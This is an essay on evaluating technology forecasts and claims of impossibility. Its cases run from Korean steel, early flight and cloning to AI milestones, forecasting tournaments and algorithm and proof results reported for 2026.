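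The UnHerd commentator mocked confident forecasts that China's economy would overtake America's, then concluded that if it does not do so within the next few decades, it probably never will. But the same formula gives reason to doubt that conclusion, since a modest change in growth rates could put China back on course to overtake. The answer also depends on how the economies are measured. When the International Monetary Fund adjusts for lower Chinese prices, China's economy passed America's in the 2010s.

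### What separates the cases

In all of the industrial cases, people knew the thing could be done because someone else had done it. Most of the governments also kept up their support for a decade or more. Neither condition distinguishes the successes from the failures, although a country without them would have poor prospects. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Case | Access to foreign machines and training | Main buyers | How fast the target moved | Result |
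|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian grain | seeds, fertilizer and advice | home | slowly, with population | reached in the 1970s |
| Korean steel | Japanese firms sold the plant and taught the staff | home industry and exporters | slowly | near the top by the 1990s |
| Chinese stealth fighter | some, including Russian engines | own air force | slowly | in service in 2017 |
| Chinese AI models | published methods, but restricted chips | home and abroad | very fast | months behind |
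| Soviet computers | restricted by Western export controls | state bodies | fast | years behind |
| Brazilian computers | limited by Brazil's own policy | protected home market | fast | policy dropped in 1992 |
| Chinese airliner engine | finished engines, but not the key methods | home airlines | slowly | unfinished |

The table has only seven cases, and anyone filling it in already knows the results, so it can suggest explanations but not prove them. Access to machines and teachers looks most important. Korea had little experience of making steel on this scale but caught up quickly with help. The Soviet Union fell behind without such help, despite its excellent mathematicians and engineers. A large home market seems to matter less than people often assume. Korea's was small, as the lenders said, and Brazil's was large enough to keep weak firms in business. Buyers who could go elsewhere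 may have done more to improve quality.

Chinese AI is unusual because the frontier advances faster than in any other row of the table, yet China has stayed close to it. One likely reason is that much of the necessary knowledge spreads through papers, downloadable models and engineers who change jobs, while much of the skill of making a turbine blade stays inside a few factories.

### "They can only copy"

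Before December 1941, many Western writers described Japanese aircraft as inferior copies. Japanese firms had learned from foreigners, and Mitsubishi had hired a British design team in the 1920s. But by 1940 Mitsubishi's Zero fighter was in combat over China, with a range and agility that few fighters could match. Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, sent warnings home, but they had little effect.

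A country's reliance on copying is weak evidence that it will never catch up, because countries often learn by copying. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO began with a Japanese design and Japanese instructors, and 13 years after producing its first steel it was training managers and workers at an American mill. Copying is also irrelevant to many forecasts, because the capability in question doesn't require original invention. India did not have to invent a new kind of wheat to feed itself, and airlines don't choose engines based on who invented the turbine.

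A remark that sounds like a forecast can also be a judgment about a single product. In a 2011 television interview, Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla, laughed at the idea of the Chinese company BYD as a rival and criticized its car and its technology. He was talking about BYD's products at the time and did not say the company could never improve. In 2025, BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

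"Why China Can't Innovate", a 2014 article in *Harvard Business Review* by Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan, is more careful than its title suggests. The authors blamed political limits on universities and companies, and did not doubt the abilities of Chinese people. They named no product or date, so BYD's cars and Moonshot's models are evidence against the title but do not settle whether those political limits hold back innovation.

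Similar arguments about institutions have been more accurate about whole industries over long periods. The Soviet government could concentrate resources on a bomb or a rocket and check whether it worked. It was much worse at getting thousands of factories to supply the software, spare parts and repairs that computer users needed, because managers were rewarded for meeting output targets. Some critics correctly predicted that central planning would hold back Soviet living standards and civilian technology, but others wrongly expected it to prevent a Soviet bomb.

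An institutional argument therefore deserves more weight when the forecaster explains how the institution will make a particular milestone harder to reach. Suppose the columnist who doubts Varenia's jet engine points out that the country's state factory is paid for each engine delivered, whether or not the engine lasts. That is a fair reason to doubt that a foreign airline will buy one by 2040, but it is little reason to doubt that Varenia can get an engine to run.

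## Telling a real limit from a missing method: flight, atomic energy, cloning and algorithms

People who doubted Korean steel or Chinese stealth fighters knew that other countries already made both. When nobody has reached a capability, a skeptic can go further and argue that it is impossible for everyone, but to establish that, the skeptic has to show that a hard limit exists.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke looked at arguments of this kind in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). His best-known conclusion, Clarke's first law, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. The law has little statistical value because Clarke chose scientists who had been wrong. Isaac Asimov later suggested an exception for cases where the public rallies fervently to an idea that elderly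 scientists reject. In those cases, he thought, the scientists are probably right.

Clarke's distinction between two kinds of mistake is more useful. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. A careful reader can catch a failure of nerve by checking the argument. The reader can't check for a fact that is still undiscovered, but can at least notice when an argument assumes there are none.

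| Forecaster | Claim | What refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| Auguste Comte, 1835 | nobody will ever learn the chemistry of the stars | analysis of sunlight in 1859 and starlight by 1864 |
| Simon Newcomb, October 1903 | a flying machine that carries a person may be impossible with known materials | the Wright brothers' flight, 17 December 1903 |
| Ernest Rutherford, September 1933 | power from transforming atoms is "moonshine" | the first nuclear reactor, December 1942 |
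| James McGrath and Davor Solter, December 1984 | simple nuclear transfer cannot clone mammals | lambs from embryo cells in 1986, Dolly the sheep in 1996 |

### Newcomb on flight

Newcomb was one of the best-known astronomers in America. He wrote his essay after Samuel Langley's full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac River, and reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He argued mainly from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must support twice as much. He concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed, and that the 150 pounds of a human pilot might be an insurmountable obstacle.

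The geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed:

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

The doubled machine can therefore carry its extra weight by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. Newcomb had explained earlier in the same essay that a tilted plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. Flying faster takes more engine power for each pound of aircraft, so the limit he called a "law of nature" depended on the engine. He considered only steam and electricity, although Langley's machine had carried a gasoline engine of about 50 horsepower.

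A bigger aircraft also doesn't have to be a scaled-up copy of a smaller one. Newcomb thought thinner wings would be too weak, but the Wrights stacked two cloth-covered wings and braced them with wire. This gave them 510 square feet of wing for about 750 pounds of machine and pilot. Newcomb also asked how a pilot could land, since an aircraft that loses its speed falls. Otto Lilienthal had already landed about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s before he died in a glider crash.

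Clarke rightly calls this a failure of nerve, because the facts were in print. But Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents, and he limited his doubts to a combination of "steel, cloth, and wire". His mistake was to think that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", when the Wrights needed only the invention.

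### Comte on the stars and Rutherford on the atom

Comte, a French philosopher, wrote that people could work out the distances, sizes and motions of the stars but could never study their chemical composition. He reasoned that chemists need a sample, and we can only look at stars. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element emits and absorbs its own set of colors, and that dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight match elements such as sodium. Within five years astronomers had used this method to identify elements in bright stars.

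Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of those dark lines by 1814, two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody knew what they meant. Comte's error was therefore a failure of imagination. He correctly described what astronomers could learn from light as they then understood it, but assumed that was all they could ever learn from it.

Rutherford's arithmetic was also right for the only method he had. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried. But when protons were accelerated through 250,000 volts, only about one in a billion split an atom. The machine therefore used roughly 15 million times as much energy as the reactions released.

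The mistake was to assume that every reaction needs a new projectile from outside. In London, Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and thought of an alternative within weeks. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. Rutherford's laboratory had discovered the neutron the year before, but nobody yet knew of an element that behaved this way. German chemists found one in December 1938, when they split uranium.

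### McGrath and Solter on cloning

Biologists had been cloning frogs since the 1950s by nuclear transfer, replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of another cell. In 1981 two researchers reported that they had cloned mice the same way, but nobody could repeat the result. In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, McGrath and Solter (1984) removed the nuclei from fertilized mouse eggs and put in nuclei from embryos at successive stages. Nuclei from two-cell embryos supported early development, but those from four-cell, eight-cell and later embryos did not.

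McGrath and Solter concluded that a mouse nucleus quickly loses its ability to produce a whole animal. They had good reason to trust their technique, since they had already produced live mice by swapping nuclei between fertilized eggs. But they had tested different nuclei in only one kind of egg, and the egg turned out to be the reason the transfers failed.

*Cloning*, a review of the field after Dolly by Campbell, Alberio and colleagues, reports that fertilized eggs gave poor results in cattle and pigs too. Unfertilized eggs worked much better. In 1986 Steen Willadsen used them to produce live lambs from the nuclei of 8- to 16-cell embryos. Dolly, born in July 1996, came from an adult sheep's udder cell, and mice followed in 1998. By 2003 biologists had cloned 14 kinds of mammal, although at most about 5% of the reconstructed embryos developed to birth. In 2007 a group at Harvard cloned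 mice with fertilized eggs by replacing the chromosomes while the egg was dividing.

The title of the 1984 paper describes what the experiment showed, and that result still stands. The problem was the paper's final sentence, which said that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible". That claim is partly defensible because it was limited to "simple" transfer, but Willadsen's procedure was not much more complicated.

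### What a proof of impossibility has to cover

All four arguments have the same gap. Even if every known design fails, one that nobody has thought of might work. An argument can rule out such designs only if it starts from something that all designs have in common.

Energy is conserved, so a perpetual motion machine, which takes in no energy, cannot keep doing work however it is built. Newcomb's essay mentions what looked like an exception, radium, which gave off heat year after year and seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". The energy turned out to come from the atomic nucleus, so radium did not violate the law.

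Squaring the circle is mathematically impossible. The task is to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. If the circle's radius is 1, the square's side must be √π. A compass and straightedge can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so no sequence of these operations can produce √π.

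Newcomb wondered whether flight would prove impossible, like squaring the circle. Lindemann had proved that the circle cannot be squared, which two thousand years of failed constructions could not have established on their own. Engineers had no such proof about flight, only a series of failed aircraft.

Even a proof of impossibility applies only under its stated conditions. Lindemann's proof that the circle cannot be squared applies to exact constructions with compass and straightedge. Approximate squares are still possible, and the ancient Greeks had already squared the circle exactly using special curves. Someone who cites a hard limit should therefore be able to say which tools and what degree of accuracy it applies to.

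### The algorithms of 2026

Research on algorithms is a good test of how far to trust experts' unproven beliefs, because the questions are exact and some eventually get final answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI models settled several of these questions at once.

| Problem | What many experts expected | What the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-digit whole numbers | about n log n steps is the minimum | slightly fewer are enough |
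| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | the exponent is 2 | the exponent is exactly 9/4 |
| Solving the logic puzzle 3SAT with n variables | the time grows exponentially with n | somewhat slower growth is possible |
| Computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant | no formula-like method is fast for large matrices | the experts were right |

The multiplication method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. According to Scientific American, mathematicians thought this was the fastest method until 1960, when 23-year-old Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster one. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum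 of 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Applying this trick repeatedly to long numbers cuts the number of steps from about n² to about n^1.58.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that two n-digit numbers could be multiplied in about n log n steps. For million-digit numbers that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with a trillion for the method taught in school. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved the conjecture in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Many experts thought no algorithm could beat n log n, though nobody had proved that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published one that does.

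David Harvey, one of the few people who know the 2021 method in detail, examined the new one in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). The new method replaces log n with log n raised to the power 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². For any number that could fit in the observable universe, this saves far less than one part in 10⁵⁰. Harvey still considers it an enormous advance because, for large enough numbers, the saving eventually exceeds all those that researchers had pursued since 1971.

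The old belief was therefore false as a claim about the theoretical minimum, but a prediction only that no one would multiply numbers noticeably faster on a real computer would still be right. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for this result or the others that OpenAI released that day, though he expected their ideas to lead to some eventually.

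Experts on matrix multiplication made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Strassen "surprisingly" lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, as Dumas and Pan (2016) put it. By 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371. Many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2, the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries to fill in.

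OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. Several mathematicians soon re-proved or extended it, and Shpilka (2026) worked out an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows, again ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion operations, n^(9/4) is a billion and n² is 100 million, so the hoped-for last tenfold reduction is impossible.

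Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how the proof works. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. This would make the networks smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented.

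Earlier results had been weaker. The blog post *limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) discusses a carefully titled paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, "Limits on All Known (And Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication". After OpenAI's October result, three mathematicians showed that the kind of argument it used could not get below 9/4. Maier points out that this barrier applied to one method, not to all algorithms. It happened to match the true limit, but nobody could have known that until the November proof.

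Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He had doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. His colleagues are a counterexample to the first half of Clarke's law, since they were distinguished scientists who said that something was possible and were wrong. Aaronson himself had wrongly expected that proving any limit above 2 would be nearly as hard as solving the most famous open problem in his field.

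The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, dates from 1965 and takes about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that the minimum in the usual theoretical model is about N times the square root of log N. A faster method was therefore possible, but there is also a real limit on how much faster it can be.

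The 3SAT result shows the risk of relying on proofs that start from an unproved assumption. Researchers had assumed for years that solving 3SAT takes exponential time, and had used this "Exponential Time Hypothesis" to derive limits for many other problems. Aaronson reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Even if the reasoning from the hypothesis to those other limits is valid, it no longer establishes them.

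These examples overstate how often experts are wrong, because surprising results attract the most attention. The limit on computing the permanent, which both Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November, had been a standard conjecture since the 1970s, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Harvey also remarks that most of the astonishing results in OpenAI's October release had at least been believed to be true. An unproved limit that nearly all specialists believe in probably deserves high confidence, perhaps 80 or 90%, but not the near-certainty that a proof would justify.

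### Fusion: possible, but late

Knowing that a technology is physically possible does little to help forecasters predict when it will arrive, as fusion power shows. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It happens in the Sun and in hydrogen bombs, so no law of nature forbids it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, who had split lithium in 1932 and now ran Britain's atomic research center, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced fusion. The laboratory withdrew the claim in May.

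Some forecasts depended on money that never came. In 1976 an American government plan gave several dates for a demonstration fusion power plant, depending on funding. At the highest level the plant would run by about 1990, and at the lowest it would never be built. Actual spending later fell below even the lowest level. Low funding explains some of the missed dates, but well-funded projects have slipped too. When the members of ITER, an international test reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start it in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034, again ten years away.

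Fusion research has made real progress. In December 2022 an American laboratory hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from it. The laboratory has since raised the yield to more than 8 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that first success. The company Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, but as of 2026 no fusion plant feeds power into a grid.

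"Fusion will never work" and "fusion power by 1975" were therefore both poor forecasts. The laser result disproved the claim that a laboratory could never get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, but it did little to show when a power company could sell fusion electricity at a price people will pay.

### Questions to put to a stated limit

1. **Which step covers the methods nobody has invented yet?** If there isn't one, the argument describes a missing method. The same applies to a predicted end to a trend, such as falling prices for solar panels.
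2. **Would the same argument rule out something that already exists?** Suppose someone says that Varenia can never build a modern jet engine because the gas inside is hotter than the melting point of the blades. That is true of engines flying today. Their makers cool the blades with air and coat them with ceramic.
3. **What did the experimenters keep the same?** McGrath and Solter changed the nucleus and kept the type of egg. Whatever nobody has varied is a good place to look for a way around the limit.
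4. **Does the proof depend on an unproved assumption?** If so, the limit is no more certain than the assumption.
5. **What discovery would break the limit, and is anyone looking for it?** Szilard could describe the reaction he needed five years before anyone found it. When people can specify the missing piece and are searching for it, "never" deserves a lower probability.
6. **If there is no hard limit, what still has to happen, and who will pay for it?** A forecaster who cannot answer this has no basis for an early date, even if the physics is sound.

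## Forecasts of what artificial intelligence would not do

People who say that computers will never do something have rarely been able to cite a hard limit. Most have argued that the known methods would not be enough, but admirers and critics often repeat this as a claim that computers will never do it.

### Chess and Go

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that no program could yet play "even amateur chess" and that one had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Many people remember him for saying that computers would never play good chess, which is not quite what he said. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found that journalists later turned that loss into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus lost to a program at MIT in 1967, which helped the story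 spread.

Dreyfus was still pessimistic about computer chess. He accepted that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess, but he listed chess and Go among the "uncomputable games". No machine can search every line of play, since there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. Strong players notice which moves matter, and Dreyfus thought nobody could write that skill down as rules for a program.

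Martin and Williams point out that this does not rule out other methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched selectively. It could also consult 700,000 stored grandmaster games and favor moves that had worked in them, so it drew on the experts' skill without anyone having to put that skill into words.

Dreyfus's general conclusion has aged worse. He wrote that significant progress on the harder kinds of task "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing prototype. The programs that now win at Go and translate between languages run on digital computers. (Their neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, so a defender of Dreyfus could claim half a point.)

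He was right to doubt the forecast he was answering. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

After Deep Blue's win, skeptics turned to Go. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That showed how weak the programs were, but not how fast they might improve. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the following March.

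Hut said "may", which left room for an earlier date. If he thought success within a hundred years was as likely as not, and the chance was the same every year, his forecast implied about a 12% chance of success within 19 years. The result should then have surprised him, but it would not have shown that his forecast was unreasonable.

### What language models would never learn

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text could not learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". By early 2023 OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

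A model cannot learn information that its training data lacks, but the weak point in LeCun's argument was his premise about what the data lacked. Even if no sentence states that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, a great many sentences about trays, carts and spilled coffee imply it. A skeptic could reply that the example became famous and so entered the training data, which is a good reason to test models on new examples of the same kind.

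The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues made a narrower claim in The New York Times in March 2023, that programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk. Readers tried the sentence, and ChatGPT interpreted it correctly. The article's larger claim was that such programs have no real understanding of language and cannot explain anything. The writers named no output that would count against this claim, so ChatGPT's correct reading did not refute it.

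Chomsky has also said that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on artificially scrambled versions of it. The models learned ordinary English more easily. The result counts against one of Chomsky's reasons for saying that the models don't understand English, but it does not settle whether they do.

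The psychologist Gary Marcus published an article in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title gives no capability and no date, so its defenders can always say that the wall is a little further on. Two months later he did much better. He named five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029, and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that it would not manage three of them:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
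- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

People could still argue over words like "reliably" and "competently", but a judge could settle most of the items on the list. Marcus also predicted in December 2022 that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would still make "shake-your-head stupid errors". It did, but the prediction gave readers little idea of what the model would be able to do.

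### Promised too soon

Simon made three other ten-year forecasts in 1957, including one that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Dreyfus reviewed progress towards that goal. A leading researcher had hailed a program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal as new, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had known it around the year 300. Another researcher had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do", which they still cannot.

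Dreyfus quotes a good explanation of such errors from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, so a working system seemed close, but they had solved the simplest ones first, and the few that remained were much harder.

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, programs match specialists at finding certain abnormalities on certain kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. A radiologist also weighs a scan against the patient's history, advises other doctors and takes responsibility for the result.

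Forecasts about driverless cars have been wrong in both directions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program. In 2010 Google revealed that its experimental cars had been driving on public roads with safety drivers aboard. Later forecasts were too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

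The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been a more careful skeptic than most. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them in public every January since. Most give a year before which he did not expect the event, and a few say "not in my lifetime". He expected a driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a big American city no earlier than 2022, the year Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and later identified it as large language models.

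Brooks's least successful prediction was probably that a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their stops would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, although Brooks stresses that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes early, so his untested dates in the 2030s and 2040s do not yet count as successes.

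### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a fairer sample than these famous quotations. In it, 169 people forecast the same questions and tried to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusual accuracy) and 89 were experts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

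The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had closed by mid-2025. The first four rows of this table show the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | reached in July 2025 |
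| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | reached |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | reached |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | reached |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

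The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because they had a common cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all of them. Even so, the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only about a 1-in-43 chance, and it happened months before the deadline.

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. A general distrust of new technology therefore does not explain their errors about AI. Albright found a similar split between computing and other fields. Builders of hydrogen and carbon-capture plants have to raise money, get permits and do the construction, and they learn from each plant only once it is running.

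Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

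One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question has a deadline and a clear source for its answer, but that answer depends on what Bostrom chooses to say as well as on the technology.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how well they expected AI to do by the end of that year, and Epoch AI reviewed their answers. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

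| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on all five tests. Its largest miss was 20 points on Cybench, where a no-change forecast would have missed by 47. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suggested two causes for the miss. Some respondents had argued that the test was hard instead of extending its trend, and others had expected companies to keep high hacking scores quiet to avoid scrutiny.

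These forecasts look much better than those from 2022, probably mainly because they covered a shorter period. Respondents had a recent score for each test, and the models that set the records in 2025 were mostly improvements on a kind that already existed. The tournament's forecasters had to predict almost three years ahead, a period in which ChatGPT and models trained to reason at length before answering were released.

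The form of the question also made the later group's error look smaller. A median forecast of 62% against a result of 82% looks like a moderate miss. If the forecasters had been asked for the chance that the Cybench score would pass 80%, many of them would have given a low number and looked as wrong as the superforecasters did about the Olympiad. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can undershoot.

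Revenue has no such ceiling, and the survey's respondents underestimated it. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed would have led to only about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

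Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to explain why the forecasts did well. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines that could do every job by 2030. But those who expected such machines later were just as accurate about the tests.

### What changed in 2026

In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. However, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. One reason was that new systems enter every two weeks, so one might pass the mark by luck.

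By July several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The systems had not been shown to outperform the superforecasters, and the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. But most of the gap that the survey had asked about closed within five months.

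Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The March scores accurately measured what models could do then, but a forecast that treated them as a lasting limit would have been wrong within about eight months.

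The Riemann hypothesis has been an open problem since 1859. If true, it puts a tight bound on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had made progress on a related problem. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis itself, and Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

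On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step.

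How much of this counts as an achievement of AI depends on the milestone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A forecast that AI would never help to prove the hypothesis has therefore failed, but this proof does not test a forecast that no AI would prove it without a mathematician's guidance.

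The August article was correct when it was published, but readers could still have erred by treating "no closer" as a forecast, because outsiders often cannot see progress on a proof until it is finished.

### Moving dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its authors then moved their dates later, and in 2026 moved them earlier again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported in April that the date by which one author saw a 50% chance of AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update moved the dates slightly earlier.

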